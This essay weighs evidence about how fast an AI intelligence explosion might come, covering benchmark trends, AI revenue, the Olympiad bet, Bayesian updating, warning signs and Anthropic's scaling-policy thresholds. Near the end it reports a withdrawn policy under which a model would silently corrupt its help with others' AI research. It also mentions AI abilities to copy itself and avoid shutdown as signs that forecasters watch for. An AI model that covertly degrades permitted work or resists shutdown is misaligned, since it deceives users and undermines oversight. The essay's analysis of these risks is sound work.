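Progress was fastest when reasoning models arrived, and the pace in 2026 was about the same as in 2025. These figures are rough. Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score is 151.5 to 158.4, so the latest rate could be anywhere from 9 to 17 points a year.

Scores for Anthropic's released models did rise faster over time on this scale. They rose about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.5, and at least 17 a year between Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164. That is at least a quarter faster, but well short of 1.9 times. Over the same period, Anthropic went from four points behind the leader to two, which supports Naam's view that much of its public acceleration was catching up with the leader. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth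 in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one of those inputs, training compute, as an explanation.

The public and private figures can both be accurate if Anthropic's fastest progress is in models it hasn't released and on tests that Epoch AI doesn't use. In that case, the public index should start to catch up. The record would reach about 173 by March 2027 at 14 points a year, or about 179 at 1.9 times that pace. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since taken the top two places, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, but a few months of releases are not enough to distinguish between these two rates.

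### When the tasks run out

METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if it has some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, the best models were completing some of its hardest tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months, so an acceleration that lasted only a few months could easily go undetected.

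When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The chart therefore stopped giving precise readings when people most wanted to know whether the trend had steepened. As Marcus pointed out, the horizon at 80% success could still be measured. Some forecasters now estimate longer horizons from Anthropic's index, but those estimates aren't evidence of acceleration independent of the index.

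Longer tasks would help, but each new 40-hour task means paying several professionals for a week's work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another approach METR has tried, which is to measure an AI's break-even point. This is the amount of money the AI can spend on a research problem before a person would get the same improvement more cheaply. METR tested six AI models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spent very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' break-even points were between $0 and $3,300. The measure is in dollars and has no fixed ceiling, but so far it covers one problem and no models newer than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

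The tasks are also tidier than real research. Naam calculates from company data that AI completes 80% of tasks that take about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, compared with hours on METR's scale. A constant gap would lower the whole line without changing its slope, so an acceleration would still be visible. Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, useful ability is growing more slowly than METR's chart suggests.

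### Scales without a natural unit

Whether AI progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose an index of AI ability is 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four successive years, a steady gain of 10 a year. Squaring each value gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, which keeps the models in the same order but makes the yearly gains grow from 300 to 500 to 700. Test results show which model is better, but they are not enough to determine which scale is right.

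Time horizons have this problem even though hours are a familiar unit. The horizon rose from about 5 hours for Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6. That increase was larger in hours than all previous progress in AI, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about nine between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5.

The spacing between models on the ECI depends on the curve Epoch AI assumes and on which benchmarks exist. Many new tests of coding, mathematics and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time of the 2024 bend. They separate strong models more sharply than the older tests did, so they may have made the same improvement look larger. METR's scale may have a similar flaw, because its trend steepened at about the point where models moved from the set of very short tasks to the longer ones. If so, the agreement between the two charts is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. WeirdML, a single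 test that stayed the same throughout, showed no bend.

Scores still depend on the mix of tests. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics tests and 164 on software engineering, a difference about as large as Mythos Preview's lead over its trend. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, revised its own index twice within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra fell from five points to two and then to zero, though neither model had changed.

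### What the economy shows so far

Dollars are a more natural unit than test scores, and if AI had transformed the economy, the change would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of testing. But economic output can rise before AI does any useful work, because building a data centre adds to output even if nobody ever uses it.

Most firms have barely begun to use AI. The US Census Bureau found that only about 17% of them did in March 2026.

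AI companies are investing as if that will change. If their plans are rational, US output would be 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030, according to a calculation described in Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. The lower figure rests on fewer speculative assumptions. Even 58 points, spread over four years, would add about 12 points to annual growth, short of the 19% in Christiano's doubling test.

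AI companies' revenue responds to AI progress sooner than national output does. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But combined growth can speed up even when each company grows at a constant rate. If one company has revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. OpenAI and Anthropic, respectively, have grown at roughly these rates, so much of the apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share.

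The price of computing power may be a better sign. It usually falls by about 30% a year as chips improve, but Todd reported that it had risen by 30% in four months. If AI workers became as useful as people, companies would bid up the price of the chips that run them. But a chip shortage during a construction boom would also raise the price.

The ordinary growth in national output so far is compatible with both Yudkowsky's and Christiano's views. Yudkowsky expects ordinary growth until the end, and Christiano expects a sharp rise only from AI much more powerful than systems that still need people for most research. Investment comes closer to testing their disagreement, because Yudkowsky thought his model all but ruled out a world that spends trillions of dollars a year on AI research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* puts the industry's spending on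 computing infrastructure so far in the hundreds of billions.

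## How much each step should change a forecast

Many impressive achievements in AI, like ordinary economic growth, provide little evidence about how fast a takeoff would be, because those who predict a fast takeoff and those who predict a slow one both expected them. By Bayes' rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it was more likely under one than under the other.

If a milestone is likely with or without an intelligence explosion, its absence should usually change a forecast more than its arrival. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster gives a 30% chance to an intelligence explosion by 2030. She thinks AI that can do a month of programming without help has a 95% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if an explosion is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. If such AI arrives by then, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06, and her forecast rises from 30%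 to 31%. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5, and her forecast falls to 18%.

Surprising events can be just as uninformative. If the forecaster had given an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 a 2% chance whether or not an explosion was coming, the proof should leave her forecast of an explosion at 30%. If she had given it a 4% chance with an explosion coming and 2% without, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and her forecast should rise to 46%. Her forecast can therefore depend heavily on whether a small probability was 2% or 4%, which hardly anyone can judge.

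### What AI revenue says about takeoff speed

In 2023 Christiano and Byrnes argued about whether the money AI was earning was evidence against a fast takeoff. On the slow view, as Christiano described it, general AI systems will be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will be earning less by then, and he guessed anywhere from $10 million a year, roughly what a team of ten might earn, to just under $10 trillion. Byrnes instead defined a fast takeoff as less than two years between the time when it is common knowledge how AGI algorithms work and the start of runaway change.

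From $10 million to $10 trillion is six factors of ten. Suppose that on the fast view AI's earnings stop short somewhere in that range, with an equal chance of stopping in each factor of ten. The chance that they get through the first k factors is then (6 − k)/6. On the slow view they are certain to get through, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the slow view is

1 ÷ (6 − k)/6 = 6/(6 − k)

Christiano guessed that large, general deep learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two factors of ten above $10 million, so the ratio was 6/4, or 1.5. He complained that people who expected a fast takeoff were not acknowledging even this much evidence.

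Byrnes replied that he had never made the prediction. He didn't regard language models as early versions of AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much they would earn. He compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium but doesn't imply that every half-life is equally likely either. He also thought the bottom of Christiano's range was absurd. No reasonable person, he argued, would have expected AI to stall below $1 billion, because the translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

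Christiano answered that anyone who makes a claim about takeoff speed is also claiming that weaker systems won't transform the world first. If they do, AGI in Byrnes's sense matters much less. He argued that some level of earnings must therefore count against a fast takeoff, even if Byrnes declines to name it. Christiano accepted that the whole update might come between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, but he asked what principle would allow $1 trillion and rule out $10 trillion. He also conceded that, strictly speaking, only about $100 trillion a year would refute the fast view.

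The choice of range makes a large difference:

| Range in which AI's earnings might stall | Ratio at $1 billion a year | Ratio at $100 billion | Ratio at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI's annual revenue alone reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025. If the industry's revenue then grew fivefold in 2026, which is slower than the eightfold annual rate Todd found early in the year, it would now be at least $100 billion. At that level, Christiano's original range gives a ratio of 3, which lowers a 50% forecast of a fast takeoff to 25%. A rough revenue figure is enough, because the ratio only rises from 2.6 at $50 billion to 3.5 at $200 billion.

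Byrnes's objection to the bottom of the range does not matter for anyone who has been updating since 2023, because going from $1 billion to $100 billion doubles the ratio in both the first row of the table (from 1.5 to 3) and the third (from 1 to 2). The top of the range matters more. Byrnes suggested that language models might end up about as important as the internet, whose effect he put at over $10 trillion, and still not change how people should think about AGI. Someone who holds that view has learned almost nothing from the first $100 billion.

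Revenue growth could have shown an early stall, but so far it hasn't. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes a projection that assumed OpenAI would slow down as other software companies do, with growth rates falling by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. It contrasts this with the growth that OpenAI and Anthropic have sustained. But Christiano said in 2023 that existing technology could easily earn $10 billion to $100 billion a year without further progress, so by his account much of the growth since then was foreseeable.

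Christiano also made a larger estimate about a different hypothesis, that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world. If it was true, he thought, the world was almost certain to see AI automating real mental work while revenue and investment grew extremely fast. If it was false, he gave such developments a chance of about 25%. The ratio is therefore about 4, and odds of 1 to 3 become 4 to 3, or 57%. He reported moving from 25% to about 50%, which is slightly more cautious. (He called this a factor of 2 because his probability doubled, but going from 25% to 50% triples the odds.)

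Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models could do should change their mind, but he reasonably doubted that the revenue added anything further. Customers pay for AI because of what it can do, so treating its abilities and its sales as separate counts much of the same evidence twice.

Another participant asked why Christiano expected a factor of 4 to change how anyone talked. Someone 90% confident of a fast takeoff has odds of 9 to 1, and dividing those by 4 still leaves them 69% confident. Christiano replied that ten factors of 2 bring a person from 99.9% down to 50%, so nobody should ignore a couple of them every few years. Ryan, the commenter who debated Byrnes in 2025, counted the massive investment in AI as evidence of about 2 to 1 in favour of a slower takeoff, and he also said this would hardly matter to someone very confident.

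Christiano is right that a view that allows anything to happen until the last moment must lose credibility relative to one that predicted what happened, but the size of that loss depends, as Byrnes rightly says, on a range he never endorsed. Byrnes did predict in the exchange that language models would level off at mostly assisting skilled people instead of replacing them, which is a better test of his view. The amount of research AI does without close supervision is much more direct evidence about that prediction than revenue is.

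### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano put probabilities on one of their disagreements in advance. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the question was whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be capable of winning gold there under the contest's time limits. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

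In July 2025, OpenAI tested its model under the same rules as the human contestants, according to a company researcher quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. People at first disagreed about whether this met the terms, but a prediction market on the question resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

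Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so it favoured him by a factor of 2, or one *bit* (one doubling of the odds). Four years without a gold medal would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, about an eighth of a bit. Even the full bit overstates how much the result shows about whose view of AI is better, because both men had thought about the question for a few hours at most, and Christiano had never worked in the field. Christiano first wrote that Yudkowsky should now get twice his weight as a forecaster, but he withdrew this as a recommendation after a reader suggested something closer to 1.05 times.

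Christiano also expected a gold medal to raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. These changes would multiply his odds of a hard takeoff by about 2.3 and double his odds of transformative AI by 2040. He reasoned that success would show that progress depends more on engineering effort and less on slow, smooth improvement in machine learning.

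There are several reasons to use a smaller number for speed. Christiano had said that he would update less if the AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, and Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that this happened. OpenAI's and Google's models solved the same five problems and failed the sixth. On a difficulty scale used by the coach of the American team, the five were rated between 5 and 25 and the sixth was rated 50. An Olympiad normally has two hard problems, and only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. A year earlier, a specialised Google system had missed gold but solved a problem rated 40. The 2025 models might well have missed gold on a more typical set of problems, and a forecast of takeoff speed should not depend heavily on which problems a committee chose.

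Christiano also listed deeper questions that the bet would not test. AI theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate. Companies had invested little in it, so a jump there, like the one in Go, is weak evidence about fields that attract heavy investment. Because proving theorems is worth little money, a gold medal could not show whether investors will put large sums into valuable uses of AI before an explosion.

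### Whether evidence about speed has arrived at all

Some people think all such updates are premature. They point out that world output has not doubled in four years, and that AI has had no visible effect on it. By Christiano's definition, then, takeoff hasn't begun, and nobody has been able to observe its speed. On this argument, the steady progress between 2020 and 2026 came before takeoff and is not evidence that takeoff will be slow.

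One reply is that takeoff has begun in a form nobody expected. Systems with very uneven abilities already speed up programming and mathematics, whereas people used to imagine takeoff starting with a single system that matched humans at everything. But anyone who gives this reply and also expects a slow takeoff has to explain why the economy in 2026 is still fairly normal. If takeoff is already under way, it looks more like the kind Christiano called fast.

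How much ordinary growth should change a forecast depends on when the forecaster expects the explosion. Suppose world output will double during 2029. For the takeoff to be slow by Christiano's test, output must also double over the four years from 2025 to 2028. It grew around 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, so it would have to grow nearly 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. Someone who expects output to double in a single year by 2029 has therefore already learned that the takeoff will probably be fast, while someone who expects this only in the 2040s has learned almost nothing about speed from the growth figures so far.

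### What silence means

How much the absence of a warning should reassure anyone depends on two numbers. Let s be the probability that a warning comes before an explosion, and f the probability that the same warning appears when no explosion is near. Silence then has probability 1 − s if an explosion is near and 1 − f if it isn't. Seeing no warning multiplies the odds of a near explosion by

(1 − s)/(1 − f)

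For a forecaster who starts at 30%, the results look like this:

| s | f | Forecast after silence | Forecast after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 79% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 8% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 28% | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 26% | 81% |

If nine in ten intelligence explosions come with a warning and false alarms are uncommon, the absence of a warning cuts the odds of an explosion to a ninth of what they were. If only two in ten do, its absence hardly changes the odds. Frequent false alarms make silence only slightly less reassuring, but they make an alarm much less useful. The last row describes a sign that rarely appears but is almost never a false alarm, such as a company announcing that it no longer needs human researchers. People should act on such a sign if it appears, but take little comfort if it doesn't.

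Gradualists and their critics disagree mostly about s. If 0.9 and 0.2 seem equally plausible, the right value to use in the formula is their average, 0.55. With f at 0.1, silence then halves the odds, and a forecast of 30% falls to 18%. But silence before an explosion is eight times as likely if s is 0.2 as if s is 0.9, so about 89% of the remaining probability of an explosion belongs to the case where most explosions come without warning. A long quiet period should therefore make people less worried overall, but it should also make them expect less warning if an explosion does come.

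The absence of a second sign should lower a forecast less if both signs can fail for the same reason. If two signs are independent and each has an s of 0.9 and an f of 0.1, the absence of both would divide the odds by 81, and a 30% forecast would fall to 0.5%. But if a secret project would hide both its computing power and its staff numbers, the absence of the second sign adds little evidence, and the forecast should stay near 4.5%, where the first absence left it.

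The formula also needs a time limit. If a sign typically appears six months before an explosion, its absence today is good evidence against one in the next few months, but it has almost no bearing on whether there will be one in two years.

### Why a forecast should equal the average of its successors

A forecaster who says what she would conclude from each possible observation has also committed herself about the present. If E is something she may or may not observe, then

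probability now = P(E) × probability after E + P(not E) × probability after not E

Suppose a forecaster gives an explosion by 2030 a 20% chance. She also gives AI an 80% chance of doing most AI research by the end of 2027, and says she would raise her forecast to 50% if that happened. These numbers conflict because, even if her forecast fell to zero whenever the milestone failed to arrive, her future forecasts would average 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, which is double her current forecast. She should either raise her forecast now or admit that the milestone would raise it less than she thinks.

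The same rule lets us work out a number that Christiano left out of his Olympiad forecast. He gave a gold medal within four years an 8% chance, and said one would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. For the average to be 30%, four years without a gold medal would have to lower his probability to about 28%. A rare event can justify a large change in a forecast, as long as its absence brings a small change in the opposite direction.

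The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a 2023 essay about this rule because he had broken it. In 2021 he had estimated a 5% risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070, and a 65% chance that the dangerous kind of AI would exist by then. Dividing the first number by the second gives a 7.7% risk if such AI exists, so he was predicting that if he ever faced it, he would be about 92% sure of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He blamed the mistake on his gut feelings, because AI had seemed abstract to him until he could talk to it.

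Carlsmith infers from the rule that nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will later be x times as high. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 1% probability should be at least 90% sure that their estimate will never reach 10%. If they can easily imagine next year's models raising it to 10%, 1% is too low.

Someone can follow the rule and still predict which way their forecast will probably move. In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% sure that the next GPT model will be frighteningly capable. They put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their forecast today is 42%. They will probably end up more worried, but the expected change is zero because an 80% chance of rising 8 points offsets a 20% chance of falling 32.

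Christiano's argument about revenue works the same way in reverse. If a forecaster gives the slow and fast views equal odds and uses his original range, there is a 92% chance that AI's earnings will grow past the first factor of ten, which would lower the forecast of a fast takeoff from 50% to about 45%. In the other 8% of cases, earnings don't grow that much, and the forecaster becomes certain of the fast view. Confidence in a fast takeoff can therefore fall slightly year after year even if a fast takeoff is coming.

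Carlsmith warns against using the rule to defend an old estimate. If someone's earlier estimate was careless, new evidence may move them further than that estimate should have allowed, and he thinks they should admit the mistake and move. A large revision can also be justified if the evidence was improbable. Lifland and Kokotajlo, for example, revised their dates in November 2026 because of an acceleration that had seemed very unlikely to them in August.

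### How much movement is too much

Forecasts can also move too often. A reader of Carlsmith's essay considered someone whose estimate swings from 20% to 30% and back ten times. By the averaging rule, an estimate of 20% has at most a 2 in 3 chance of rising to 30%, and an estimate of 30% has at most a 7 in 8 chance of falling to 20%. The chance of ten round trips is therefore at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about half a percent. Anyone who expects their estimate to keep swinging like this for the next year isn't weighing evidence properly.

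The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this idea into a general test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, which is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, total movement must equal the fall in uncertainty on average.

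If today's forecast p is the average of tomorrow's forecast q, then the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². Adding this up over many days cancels every term except the average squared forecast on the last day and the squared forecast on the first. The last forecast is either 0 or 1, so it equals its own square, and its average is the original p. The squared changes therefore add up, on average, to p − p², or p(1 − p).

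The squared changes in a forecast that starts at 30% and ends in certainty should add up to 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, on average. For example, if the answer comes all at once, there is a 30% chance of a jump of 0.7 and a 70% chance of a drop of 0.3, so the average squared change is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. A change of ten percentage points adds 0.01, so it takes about 21 of them to reach that total. Christiano's move from 30% to 50% after a single high school mathematics contest, the Olympiad, would account for 0.04, or about a fifth of the total.

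The 0.21 is an average over many forecasts, so one person can exceed it by bad luck. A forecaster who went from 30% to 90% and then to zero would have a total of 1.17 and might have done nothing wrong. But someone whose forecasts jump with every new model, and who is no closer to certainty after two years, is probably overreacting. A forecaster who becomes nearly certain after only small changes to their forecast has probably underreacted.

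### Which questions would change people's minds

If early signals were strong, people who disagree about AI should be able to name observations that would narrow their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to spend eight weeks looking for such observations. The participants were forecasting whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, so the results bear only indirectly on an intelligence explosion.

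The two groups barely changed their forecasts. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant went from 25% to 20%, though many said their changes had nothing to do with the project's arguments. One of the best questions they found that would be settled by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would discover dangerous abilities in AI, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close about 1.2 percentage points, or 5%, of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. AI's near-term economic effects and its progress on many abilities, which take up much of the public debate, seemed unlikely to change many minds.

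This is partly because the groups agreed about much of what comes first. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Much of their disagreement was about how quickly the second event would follow the first, which is close to a disagreement about takeoff speed, so evidence about when AI will match people can't resolve it.

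In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to find better forecasting questions. They turned the answers into 75 questions and had eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 worried experts rate the most promising ones. Each rater estimated how likely an event was and how it would change their probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Among questions that would be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

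Both groups gave the top rating for 2030 to the same event, in which AI systems stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling, or using their money or the internet. It would multiply the superforecasters' average probability of extinction, 0.25%, by about 13, and the experts' 17% by about 2. But the superforecasters expected that learning whether it had happened would remove only about 3.6% of their uncertainty, because the event is unlikely. A question about revenue from deep learning came second for the superforecasters and fourth for the experts. High revenue would multiply the superforecasters' probability by 2.5 and the experts' by 1.2. So the superforecasters regarded high revenue as a sign of danger, even though Christiano treats it as evidence for a slower and generally safer takeoff. Only four to eight people answered each question, so one strong opinion could put an event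 at the top.

Another approach is to see whose near-term forecasts are accurate, then trust those people about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk were all close to zero.

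The experts had done better on AI. Across four tests of AI ability, they had given an average probability of about 25% to the progress that occurred, compared with about 10% for the superforecasters. For Olympiad gold by July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%. That result favours Yudkowsky's forecast of 16% over the experts' by a factor of about 2 and over the superforecasters' by about 7. But over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Accuracy on AI questions might predict good judgement about an explosion better than general accuracy does, but four tests are too few to tell.

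A newer panel shows how slowly most people have updated. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the second round, which began in April 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 80% of software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours at the time. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. (Naam read METR's chart as showing about four hours.) The panel's median date for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all desk work at a reasonable cost, was 2050. An expert whose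 December forecast has almost come true in May should clearly raise that forecast. Whether to change the 2050 date as well depends on how much less likely such fast progress this spring would have been if AGI were 24 years away than if it were closer.

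## What to do when the warning may not come

The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does not expect AGI until 2050, but Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that a distant date alone doesn't justify waiting to prepare. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers spotted a spaceship and knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Anyone who wanted to put off the work would have to produce a schedule showing what to do and how long before the landing to start. Yudkowsky complains that people who want to wait for a sign of AGI don't say what that sign would be, and he regards this as procrastination.

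Russell's comparison shows that a distant date doesn't justify doing nothing. It is less useful for deciding how much to do, because the aliens in it are certain to arrive at a known time, whereas an intelligence explosion may never happen.

Acting without evidence also has drawbacks. It takes money and attention away from existing problems, and people who raise a false alarm will find it harder to get people to listen next time. Early measures may also target the wrong technology. If Byrnes is right that a single graphics card could train a human-level system, rules for giant data centres would not cover it. Anthropic has already dropped one early assumption about what to guard against. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, it originally planned stronger safeguards for AI that could copy itself and keep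 itself running. In 2024 it decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require them.

Anthropic also faced a backlash over a precaution in June 2026, when it announced that it would covertly limit its AI's help with some kinds of AI development, citing recursive self-improvement. It expected the policy to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) objected to a model that would silently corrupt its answers to slow down other people's research, and Anthropic withdrew the policy after widespread outrage among researchers. Some of the anger was about the secrecy, so an open restriction might have provoked less of it.

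Some research also takes less work if it is done later. Yudkowsky estimated in 2017 that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. He was arguing that AGI may be closer than it feels, but his estimate is also a reason to leave some safety research until the tools improve. That reason is weaker for legislation, which better tools speed up much less.

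### Lead time and response time

A warning is useful only if it comes early enough for a measure to take effect after people decide on it. If a law takes two years to draft, pass and put into force, a signal that comes 18 months before the law is needed is too late. The same signal would leave plenty of time for a company to cancel a training run.

In Chan and colleagues' example, AI progress becomes ten times as fast 17 months after AI takes over all AI research. If lawmakers started drafting a law on the day AI took over the research, they would finish seven months after progress reached that speed. If they had already passed the law and a regulator needed only a month to activate it, it would take effect 16 months before then.

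Reporting also uses up lead time. Anthropic's policy requires a general risk report every three to six months. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. But the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, which could be long after the model starts to pose those risks.

Governments can act fast when they already have the power to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. New safeguards take much longer. Chan and colleagues warn that legal, institutional and physical ones can take years to establish. AI may speed up the design of both viruses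 and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to one person at a time.

People also need time to think. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes the last century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been "filled with far more risks".

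### What waiting costs

Whether to prepare now or wait for a warning depends on how often a warning would come early enough to prepare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing loses 5 units of value and an explosion without preparation loses 100. The probability of an explosion is 20%, and if none is coming, there is a 10% chance of a false alarm. Assume also that preparation prevents the entire loss from an explosion, and that preparing loses the same 5 units before or after a warning.

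Preparing now costs 5 whatever happens. The average cost of waiting is

p × [s × 5 + (1 − s) × 100] + (1 − p) × f × 5

where p is the probability of an explosion, s is the chance that a usable warning precedes it, and f is the chance of a false alarm. If s is 50%, an explosion costs someone who waited 52.5 on average. Multiplying by 20% gives 10.5, and false alarms add 0.4, for a total of 10.9. That is more than twice the cost of preparing now. If s is 95%, waiting costs only about 2.4, less than half the cost of preparing now.

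| Probability of an explosion | Cost of waiting if a usable warning comes 50% of the time | Cost of waiting if it comes 95% of the time | Waiting is cheaper than preparing now if s is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 20% | 10.9 | 2.4 | 81% |
| 50% | 26.5 | 5.1 | just over 95% |

Two people who both put the chance of an explosion at 20% can therefore disagree about whether to prepare, because one expects a reliable warning and the other doesn't. Someone who puts the chance at 5% can reasonably wait for a warning even if it is fairly unreliable.

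False alarms matter less than missed warnings in this example. If false alarms came half the time instead of 10% of the time, the expected loss from waiting for a 95% reliable warning would be about 4, which is still less than 5. But the example leaves out lost credibility. If people stop responding after a few false alarms, a warning that comes 95% of the time might get a response only half the time.

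The assumption that early preparation works perfectly is also generous. Suppose preparing now prevents only half the damage because nobody knows yet what the technology will look like, while preparing after a warning prevents all of it. The expected loss from preparing now is then 15 (5 for the preparation plus 20% of 50), and waiting has a lower expected loss even if a usable warning comes only half the time.

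### Thresholds that commit a company to act

A company can also promise to take certain measures if its AI reaches a certain level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

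The current version took effect on July 8, 2026. Its threshold for automated AI R&D has two alternative conditions:

- Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
- AI abilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and likely that the trend will lead to even greater acceleration.

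If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate gives two ninefold gains in a year, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, Anthropic judged that the threshold had not been crossed. It saw no sustained doubling caused by AI, and it did not think the model was close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. METR's November estimate of 1.9 can't show whether the pace has since doubled, because its interval includes 2. Even if the pace had clearly doubled, Anthropic would still have to judge what caused the doubling and whether it would continue.

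Anthropic has also had trouble deciding what to measure. In April it clarified that the doubling referred to AI abilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress weakened, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, so it is a late signal by design. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards.

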